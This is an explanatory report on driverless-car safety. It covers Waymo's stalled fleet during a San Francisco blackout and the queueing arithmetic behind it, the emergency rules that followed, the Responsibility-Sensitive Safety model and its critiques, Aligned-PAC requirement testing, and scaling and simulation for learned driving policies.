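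This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., close to sunset, requests began to arrive much faster than usual and the answers slowed down. Waymo hasn't said whether darkness lowered its software's confidence. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays and cars held up by other drivers, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

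The city's records give a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. The agency thinks these records miss many incidents, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

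Experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to their assistants, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests.

### How the queue grows

A large part of a fleet can stop even if its cars ask for help at only a small share of junctions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each reach a dark junction every 3 minutes and ask for confirmation at 5% of them. Together they send about 13.3 requests a minute. If ten assistants each answer one request a minute, the backlog grows by 3.3 a minute. After half an hour, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait about 10 minutes.

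The queue would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more junctions. With that correction, 79 cars are waiting after half an hour. The number levels off at 200, a quarter of the fleet, with each car waiting 20 minutes.

Stopped cars can also block each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that assistants may have to release some cars before others can move, which is hard to do if the system treats each car separately. If a third of the answers go to cars that are stuck behind another waiting car and have to ask again later, the ten assistants release only 6.7 cars a minute. In the same calculation, the queue then levels off at 400 cars, each waiting an hour. Smith, who was speculating before Waymo had explained the delays, suggests that a badly managed queue can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

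On an ordinary day, ten assistants would look like enough. If each of the 800 cars independently asks for help once every 200 minutes, an average of four requests arrive per minute. More than ten arrive in only about one minute in 350, and the assistants soon catch up. The blackout gave all the cars the same reason to ask at the same time, and help planned for independent requests fails when that happens.

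A larger fleet can make this worse. In a fleet of 8,000 cars, independent requests average 40 a minute and vary proportionally less by chance. Sixty assistants would therefore be enough on ordinary days, because more than sixty requests would arrive even less often than one minute in 350. To save money, a manager could reasonably hire only sixty, which is fewer per car than the smaller fleet had. In a blackout, the queue would then level off at about 4,400 cars, more than half the fleet.

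Waymo's explanation is consistent with this. It set up the confirmation checks in its early days, out of caution, and says they worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown, so the same policy produced many more requests.

### When a question is worth the wait

The number of cars already waiting is an environmental parameter. Suppose a car at a dark signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision if it crosses without confirmation and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. In the junction example's units, crossing at once has a penalty of 100, while asking first has a penalty of 10 plus the number of seconds the car waits.

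| Time until the answer | Penalty for asking | Penalty for crossing at once | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 | 100 | Ask |
| 10 minutes | 610 | 100 | Cross |

The car should ask for help if it expects an answer within 90 seconds. It can't judge the wait from its own cameras, so the company would have to send it an estimate. Without one, the car could still wait 90 seconds for an answer and then treat the signal as a four-way stop. In the long queue, that would reduce the penalty from 610 to 190.

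While the ten assistants have a backlog, each request also delays every later one by six seconds. If the backlog lasts an hour and 800 more requests arrive, a single request adds a total of 80 minutes to their waits. A car that decides whether to ask based only on its own wait will therefore ask too often.

But Waymo had a good reason to make its cars wait. At the odds in this example, 800 unconfirmed crossings an hour would cause a collision about every 75 minutes. That ranks as better under the objective than 800 waits of ten minutes each, though a company with that many crashes would not stay in business for long, and pedestrians would bear much of the danger. It is better to reduce the cars' uncertainty than to program them to ignore it.

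### Telling the cars about the blackout

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Its staff also get an alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase.

Marking the region can be very effective, because how far the software can trust a "dark" classification depends on how many signals are dark. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 in 500 signals is dark, and that the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 lit signals for dark ones, perhaps because of glare. A signal classified as dark then has a 33% chance of being lit. It could be red, with cross traffic that won't stop, so the car has good reason to ask for help. In an area where 90% of signals are dark, the same classification is wrong only about once in 9,000 times.

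The cars at these junctions all lacked much the same fact, so one message could replace thousands of separate answers. In the invented queue, the backlog disappears if cars ask for help at 3.75% of junctions instead of 5%, and at 1%, three assistants would be enough.

The message has to be up to date. If the region stays marked after the power returns, the software will be too likely to classify a signal as dark. A blackout also creates problems that the mark doesn't solve, such as drivers who ignore the four-way stop.

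Waymo suspended its service during the blackout and told its cars to pull over and park, but this did not clear the streets quickly. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Pulling over also works best for one car at a time, because a few hundred cars in a traffic jam can't all reach a free kerb at once.

### Who should have foreseen it

Waymo called the outage a unique challenge, but Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Koopman called the failure entirely foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

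In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. During the December blackout, they called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it probably on hold.

Those calls came about once every ten minutes. One person who did nothing else could probably have answered most of them promptly. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed its hotline answers. If so, the company could improve the hotline cheaply by giving it staff who can't be called away to help cars.

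Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. Under SAE's scale of automation, a level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car can depend on a person to take over. He suggests that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A minimum standard would rule out some stops in the middle of a junction, but it couldn't simply ban stopping in a lane, because the Cruise car should have done exactly that.

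Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but would not disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

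### Rules for the next emergency

California's DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's electronic order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

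The 30-second rule deals directly with the time dispatchers spent on hold. The two-minute rule is harder to satisfy in a blackout, because a car that is waiting for an answer, or stuck behind another waiting car, may not be able to leave even if the company sends the order in time.

A separate state law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires operators to provide stronger support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance's 40-minute delay would have passed that threshold, but a 25-minute delay would not, even though it could be just as serious for the patient.

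Legislators disagreed with the industry's defenders about how to guarantee enough help. An earlier version of the bill required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger cars, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The 800 cars in the invented blackout would then need 160 assistants, although 14 could keep up with the requests. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that an even stricter ratio, one to three, ignored how often cars ask for help. That is a fair criticism of a fixed ratio, but the rate of requests on ordinary days is also a poor guide, because a regulator who relied on it would have approved the ten assistants.

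A bill digest published by CalMatters describes a different requirement, enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That number depends on the emergency the company plans for. The capacity also doesn't help much without people to answer, and an earthquake could cut the connection altogether, leaving the cars with only their fallbacks.

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after driverless taxis blocked first responders, and will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). San Francisco wants companies to test such plans in exercises with city agencies, and wants the requirements to increase with fleet size. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had proposed compulsory emergency simulations in a paper he co-wrote two months before the blackout.

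Exercises are useful because ordinary driving provides little evidence about shared emergencies. By the time of the blackout, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a person at the wheel. Those miles included many separate junctions, pedestrians and parked lorries, but probably only a handful of citywide emergencies. Each citywide emergency, like a closed freeway lane, counts as roughly one test.

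## A mathematical rule for safe driving and what it leaves open

Like citywide emergencies, most kinds of serious crash are too rare for a company to learn much about them from ordinary driving. A designer can instead try to prove in advance that a car will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of rules for doing this, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

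No rule can keep a car out of every crash. A car with vehicles on all sides has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed only to ensure that the car is never to blame for a crash, and it defines blame with formulas that a computer can check. The formulas express common-sense principles, such as not cutting in recklessly and braking for somebody who is in the way even when you have priority.

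### The safe following distance

Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane and the front car suddenly brakes. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes as hard as a reasonable driver ever would, while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car then reacts and brakes less hard than the front car. The safe distance is the gap it needs to stop without a collision:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

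| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | Lowest rate at which the rear car will then brake | 4 m/s² |
| b₂ | Highest rate at which the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car travels 10.4 metres before it brakes, speeding up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, which the formula subtracts because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. This leaves a safe distance of about 43 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

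When the gap is shorter than this, the situation is dangerous and each car has a *proper response*. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a, and it must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b₂. If the cars collide, investigators go back to the moment when the gap last became unsafe before the crash. Any driver who broke these limits after that moment is to blame, so both drivers may be at fault.

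The limit b₂ describes reasonable braking, and the car may be able to brake harder. A front driver who brakes harder than b₂ while another car is too close behind therefore shares the blame for a crash. RSS has a similar safe distance for cars that are side by side, and it counts a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

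Suppose the gap is safe when the front car starts to brake, and the rear car responds properly. After the moment their speeds match, the front car is slower until both have stopped, because it brakes harder. The gap shrinks during that time, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. It was positive at the start, and the formula ensures that it is still positive at the end.

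The proof for a whole journey repeats this argument. Two cars that begin at a safe distance can't collide until the distance becomes unsafe. At that point both respond properly, which prevents a collision until they are at a safe distance again or have stopped getting closer. The next time the distance becomes unsafe, the same reasoning applies.

Each response only limits how a car may accelerate, brake or steer, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined the limits so that they don't contradict each other. A car in the middle of a queue must brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the car ahead and at 8 m/s² or less because of the car behind, so any rate from 4 to 8 satisfies both limits. The car can therefore check each neighbour separately, making 20 checks for 20 nearby cars, however many combinations of their movements are possible. In the terms used for the robot in a crowd, RSS is worst-case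 planning over a set that contains only reasonable behaviour.

The proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can fail when this assumption is false. Suppose a car that will brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, since the car would stop well before the lorry does. But the car is briefly faster than the lorry and would hit it unless it started at least 2.4 metres behind. The paper also gives a corrected formula for such cases.

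Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), noted that the existing proofs were done by hand, which makes mistakes easy to imagine in more complex scenarios. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used RSS as a case study in formal verification.

### Somebody has to know the road

The formula also holds on a wet road, but with different braking rates. If rain halves both rates, the safe distance in the example rises from 43 to 76 metres.

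| Situation | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| Wet road | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 76 m |
| Rear car on a slippery patch, front car on dry road | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 101 m |
| Dry road, rear car will brake as hard as the front car | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m |

Suppose the car's software doesn't detect that the road is wet and keeps a gap of 43 metres. In the worst case, the car will hit the stopped car in front at about 11 metres per second, even though it followed the rule by its own calculation. The proof doesn't cover this crash because it applies only if the car can brake at 4 m/s².

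Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the parameters vary with the road surface and wanted regulators to set them. Even if regulators set values for rain and ice, the car still has to find out which apply. Braking also depends on slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes, and a car can judge its own brakes more easily than those of the car in front. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. The distances ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. The longest was for a car on ice behind one that stops almost instantly.

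A car that always kept the longest following distance would be useless on a summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as flat dry roads and steep icy roads, each with its own limits on braking. The proof holds within each small domain. The remaining uncertainty is which domain the car is in, which the software can estimate from maps, weather reports and occasional brake tests. It can also switch limits early, for example before a bridge on a nearly freezing day.

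This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the guarantee depend on how accurately the software assesses the road. If that assessment is wrong on one trip in a thousand, the proof does not protect the car on that trip. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the study, which makes the study's account of these limits more credible.

### People the car can't see

RSS requires a car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any reasonable speed. How cautious this makes the car depends on what counts as reasonable. If a child could run out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at no more than about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h).

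Koopman and colleagues point out that if cars treated every parked vehicle this way, traffic would be permanently gridlocked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't dart into its path. If a child does, the car must respond once it detects her, but it isn't to blame for a collision it can no longer avoid.

The goal was to carry the passenger safely without hurting anyone else, and avoiding blame is only a proxy for that. A car could hit several children a year without ever being at fault. Koopman and Widen therefore treat avoiding negligent driving as one of several criteria for a safe enough car. They also want the car to be at least as safe overall as human drivers, and to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

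A better assumption would depend on context. Koopman and colleagues would have the car slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may well be following it, and drive more cautiously near a stadium after a match. Both responses rely on judgements of probability, which the original proof was meant to avoid.

Hidden vehicles can cause a crash for which RSS assigns nobody direct blame. Suppose a car follows another at the safe distance of 43 metres, and the one ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. If the stationary car is 43 metres away when it comes into view, the following car will hit it if it brakes at 4 m/s², which takes 68 metres, but not if it brakes at 8 m/s², which takes 39. Under RSS, the following driver could assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke this rule but wasn't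 in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the gap and prove that such crashes can't happen if every driver complies.

### Drivers who break the rules

Not every driver complies, so RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. Suppose a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind would hit it if it braked at the usual 4 m/s², but would stop with less than a metre to spare if it also braked at 8, so RSS requires the harder braking. If the gap had been 10 metres, the cars would have collided in the worst case even with the harder braking, and the driver who cut in would have been to blame.

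Assigning blame can be harder in practice than the definition suggests. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that if two cars receive each other's positions with a delay, they may calculate different start times for the dangerous situation. Deciding what counts as responsible driving is also difficult. If something blocks the road, a driver may have to enter the oncoming lane briefly, and *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) argues that software has to infer from the context whether this is acceptable.

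RSS can't help in a situation for which nobody has written a rule. Hasuo explains that every kind of scenario needs its own safety condition, response and proof, and that there are a huge number of scenarios. For example, a rule about distances between vehicles wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, because those lanes are often empty. Rulebooks, which rank violations rather than limit the permitted actions as RSS does, also need somebody to think of the rule.

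Hasuo proposes using RSS as a safeguard around a more complex planner. The planner, which may be a neural network, drives the car as long as a simple program confirms that the distances are safe. When a distance is about to become unsafe, the program switches control to a second, simpler controller that carries out the proper response. Engineers need to verify only the two simple parts, because the planner can't override them.

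In a situation that the rules don't cover, the planner works without the guard, but the car is no less safe than it would be without RSS. Engineers can add rules one at a time, and Hasuo argues that a proved rule will remain valid for decades. That is true of the proof, but the braking rates may need updating sooner as tyres and brakes change. The guard also relies on the car's sensors, so it would have done little to help the Cruise car whose software registered a pedestrian in front of it as being beside it.

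### Slower traffic

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 20 metres per second, with cars 5 metres long, a gap of 43 metres allows about 1,500 cars an hour in each lane, and the wet-road gap of 76 metres allows about 890. A gap of 30 metres, which is 1.5 seconds of travel, allows about 2,060. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that motorway drivers often keep less than 1.5 seconds apart.

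Automated cars could recover much of this loss by reacting faster and braking harder when necessary. If the rear car responds in 0.3 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and will brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 16 metres. Passengers would feel the hard braking only when a distance became unsafe. *Vision Zero* (2019) applies the same reasoning to driver assistance in ordinary cars. It proposes preventive braking that acts before an emergency, without slowing all traffic.

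A related criticism is that RSS reacts too late and too abruptly. Careful drivers ease off when they anticipate trouble, so they seldom need to brake hard. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by European Commission researchers, compares RSS with the two driver models in UN Regulation 157, the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. In all three, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The researchers' own model also allows gentle braking in anticipation. It was the best of the four at distinguishing preventable from unpreventable situations in real traffic data, and a proposed amendment to the regulation includes it. The researchers were testing their own model, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

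### RSS and the standards

Engineers have since tried to agree on the assumptions used in models like RSS. IEEE, a professional society that publishes technical standards, issued standard 2846 in April 2022. It defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that designers must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. The front car's hardest braking in the safe-distance formula is an assumption of this kind.

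The standard is technology neutral, so a company can comply without using RSS. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes ways to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a scene develops and check the results. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025.

The standard gives regulators and companies a useful common list of assumptions to debate, but it doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE states that compliance doesn't guarantee overall safety. Industry also had a large part in writing it. IEEE (2022) reports that Jack Weast, who co-wrote the study of braking distances, chaired the working group for more than two years before a Waymo employee became acting chair. Companies know the most about how their cars work, but they also benefit if the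 assumptions are easy to meet.

### Many requirements instead of one

A following distance is much easier to write as a formula than "drive safely and comfortably". In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the inventors of RSS, suggest using a large collection of specific requirements to represent a goal that nobody can write down completely. They ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others it has never encountered.

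The argument starts from the problem of training a car to imitate human drivers. Drivers take slightly different positions on a wide road, and a model scores better if it predicts the exact spread of those positions. Hazards are so rare that they hardly affect the average score. A model can therefore become a better imitator overall while handling hazards worse.

As an invented example, suppose 1 scene in 10,000 contains a hazard. The loss in each scene is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human driver's action, so a lower loss is better.

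| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ordinary scenes | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Probability of avoiding the hazard, as the human did | 50% | 99% |
| Average loss in hazards | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Collisions in 1,000 hazards | 500 | 10 |

Model A gains 0.01 in almost every scene and loses 0.68 in one scene in 10,000. Averaged over all scenes, its gains are nearly 150 times its losses, so training on this average would favor A even though it has 50 times as many collisions.

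Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement its own loss function ℓ, distribution of examples D and threshold τ, the highest average loss that counts as acceptable. For a hazard requirement, ℓ could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, D could contain only hazards, and τ could be 0.02. T is a probability distribution over requirements. The aim is to find the model h that minimises

P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ]

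where the requirement (ℓ, D, τ) comes from T and the example x comes from D. E is the average over examples and P is the probability over requirements, so the formula gives the chance that the model fails a randomly drawn requirement.

Suppose there is also an imitation requirement with a threshold of 2.05. Both models pass it, and A's better score doesn't count in its favor. A fails the hazard requirement because it collides half the time, while B passes, so B is the better model under this objective.

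The objective weights each failure only by the probability of drawing that requirement from T. If T contains 100 equally likely requirements, a model that fails only the one about children scores as well as a model that fails only the one about smooth cornering. A designer can rank the requirement about children higher in a rulebook, or give it more weight, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

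### Checking unseen requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their framework *Aligned-PAC learning*. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs before its performance carries over to new examples from the same source. Aligned-PAC learning applies the same analysis to whether the learner meets requirements.

The first theorem is about testing a finished model. For each requirement, testers square the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or record zero if the model passes. They average these values separately over the requirements used in training and over new ones. The gap between the two averages indicates how much worse the model does on requirements it wasn't trained on.

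To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each,

with both numbers rounded up. Testers also draw N times from the training requirements, with k new examples each time, so the total is 2Nk examples. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, N is 3,506 and k is 10. That makes 70,120 examples, half of them for the training requirements.

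An error of 0.1 is larger than it looks, because losses and thresholds are between 0 and 1 and the theorem uses squared violations. A model that missed every threshold by 0.32 would have an average squared violation of about 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model that misses every requirement by the same amount has no gap.

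Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method whose total number of examples grows more slowly as the error shrinks, and prove that no method's total can grow more slowly still. But with the constants in their proof, it needs about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simpler method only for errors below about 0.0015.

Testers who only want to know whether a model meets most requirements can use a smaller test of 2,100 examples. They draw 60 requirements, try the model on 35 examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold on all 60. A model that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 will pass this test at most 5% of the time.

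For rare collisions, though, a margin of 0.1 is far too large. If a requirement allows a collision in 1 of 1,000 hazards, a model that collides in 1 of 10 exceeds the threshold by 0.099, which is still within the margin. Testers would need about 350,000 examples of each requirement to detect an excess of 0.001 with the same test.

### Meeting the requirements in training

These tests detect failures but don't correct them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a model on a weighted average of the requirements, raising the weights of those it does badly on, and repeating the process. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each trip. They prove that this system will meet every training requirement if some single model can meet them all by some margin and each round of training comes close to the best possible result for its weights.

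Both assumptions are demanding. If one requirement is to stay stopped for a school bus and another is never to block an ambulance, no model can meet both in every scene. The number of rounds is also impractical. For 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 31,700 separately trained models. It guarantees only their average performance, so a passenger could still be assigned a model that performs badly.

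A learner that meets every training requirement may still fail unseen ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs in order to succeed on unseen ones. A company can use their tests to check whether a particular model does so, but the tests don't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

### When the world adds new requirements

The testing theorem holds regardless of how complex the model is or how it works inside. But engineers have to finalize the model before they draw the test sample. If they use the failures to improve the model, they need a new sample to test the new version. This matters in practice because Waymo's trouble with school buses began when a software release changed how its cars made predictions.

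Above all, the theorem assumes that testers sample the requirements independently from a fixed population, which contains only what its designers put into it. Suppose a company built the population from every freeway closure it knew of, with signs on ramps and cones between lanes, and its cars passed the test. The result wouldn't cover a traffic break, in which a moving police car closes the road, and a larger sample from the same population wouldn't help.

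For example, suppose a model fails 1% of the requirements in the tested population, and requirements from new kinds of situation later make up 5% of those that matter on the road. If the model fails all the new ones, its overall failure rate is about 6%. Testing a million more of the old requirements would give a more precise estimate of the 1% failure rate but no information about how the model handles the new requirements.

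The model may well handle some of the new situations if it has learned the broader idea that people can close a road. A company could check this by leaving whole kinds of situation out of training, such as every scene in which police direct traffic, and then testing the model on them. If it left out requirements at random instead, most would have near-duplicates in the training set, and the test would be too easy. Even the harder test covers only kinds of situation that somebody has already thought of.

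Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and search for missing ones by studying how models fail. It could write far more requirements than a team of engineers, but it might share the driving model's blind spots. If the agent adapts its requirements to the model's failures, the population of requirements is no longer fixed and the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that adapts would probably be more useful for testing in an open environment, but they acknowledge that it needs a different analysis.

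Until that analysis exists, a company could add the latest incidents to the population every few months, draw a new sample and repeat the test. But a new kind of situation would enter the population only after a car had encountered it on the road.

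## Training on more of the world: fleet data, simulation and rare events

Most of the remedies so far require someone to write something down in advance, such as a ranking of rules or a list of excluded roads. The best argument for training a policy on large amounts of driving is that nobody has to list every situation beforehand. A neural network receives data about the road and adjusts its internal numbers until its actions resemble those of good drivers. If those drivers slow down for wet leaves, the network can learn to do the same, even if no engineer anticipated that case.

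A fleet also encounters far more situations than any one person does. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo's safety data page puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026, so the fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week between those dates. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year for 55 years covers about 700,000 miles, and may never encounter an event that happens once in a million miles, whereas the fleet encounters it about four times a week.

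The network also doesn't need training on every combination of parameters. If most of their effects are separate or follow common patterns, a network trained on many pairings of rain, lorries and ambulances has a fair chance of handling all three together. It may also learn broad ideas. For example, recordings of people slowing down behind police cars in a hundred settings could teach it to stay behind a police car that is weaving across a freeway.

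### How a learned driver works

Early driverless cars had a separate program for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's move to fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes the design of Waymo's central model, the Waymo Foundation Model. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. A slower part, a vision-language model trained on both images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as an officer directing traffic around a collision. A third part, the world decoder, uses the output of both to produce driving actions and predict what other road users will do. Waymo uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student"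 models that can run on the car's computer.

Waymo checks this model in two ways. The Critic, a separate AI system, looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road, so the driving model isn't used to evaluate itself. A validation layer on the car tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. This resembles the arrangement Hasuo proposed for RSS, except that Waymo's validation layer itself uses AI.

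Tesla has gone further in removing hand-written parts. Its release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (2024) described a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. In an *end-to-end* system, one network turns camera images into driving commands. It can use anything visible in the image, whereas a system that first converts the scene into a list of objects loses whatever the list has no category for. But engineers can't easily find out why an end-to-end system acted as it did, a drawback Waymo stresses. If a car drove past a police officer, for example, they would have trouble telling whether it had failed to recognise him or had recognised him but given him too little weight.

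### What more data buys

Waymo researchers ran the largest published test of this approach, described in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into nearly 60 million half-minute segments. From five seconds of history, their models predict the next eleven seconds of each road user's motion one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts text one word at a time.

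The group trained 84 models of different sizes and measured how the prediction error L fell as the amount of computing C rose. The best fit was

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative. The first term shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computing, and L∞ is a floor. The best use of ten times the computing was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as much data.

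Several earlier studies had found that better prediction does not always produce better driving, so Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model a route and let it drive in simulated 30-second scenes. A run failed if the model caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell steadily with more computing. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as a whole, but the test mostly measures resemblance to a human driver and doesn't show how the models handle the rarest scenes.

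This kind of improvement is also slow. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in computing halved the failures, making them a thousand times rarer would take ten such increases, or ten billion times the computing. At the ratio that Baniodeh and colleagues found best, it would also take about 25,000 times as much driving data.

They do not know what causes the floor. It may reflect real unpredictability in how people move, or the study's limited data and simplified inputs. Driving could still become safer even if prediction doesn't improve, since a car that can't predict whether a cyclist will turn can leave room for both possibilities. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar flattening in a smaller simulator, where a model trained to imitate recorded driving improved little after about 20,000 scenes.

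Choosing training data well can greatly reduce how much is needed. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their recordings into groups and estimated how quickly data from each group improved the driving score. They repeatedly added data from the group with the largest expected gain, and did better than other selection methods with up to 80% less data. The score combines several measures of compliance with driving rules. This method would add little data on a hazard that hardly affects the score, unless the designers gave that hazard its own measure.

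### Simulating what the fleet never met

If the fleet rarely encounters a situation, engineers can try to simulate it. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes that an engineer describes in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant in the road and a tornado. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never directly observed.

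The simulated traffic has to react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, other drivers repeat their recorded movements even if the car brakes or swerves in front of them. In a *closed-loop* simulation they respond, so the car can learn from the consequences of its actions. The car also encounters situations that good human drivers avoid. A car that has only imitated good driving may drift slightly off course, reach a situation its training didn't cover, and drift further.

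Training on synthetic rare events can help considerably. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports tests on 53 rare events in a closed-loop simulator. Training on synthetic versions of such events raised a driving model's average score from 0.534 to 0.748, almost as high as the 0.764 it reached when trained on real recordings from several cameras. The model trained on synthetic data had no collisions, which is encouraging, but a model that crashed in 5% of such events would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 53 without a collision.

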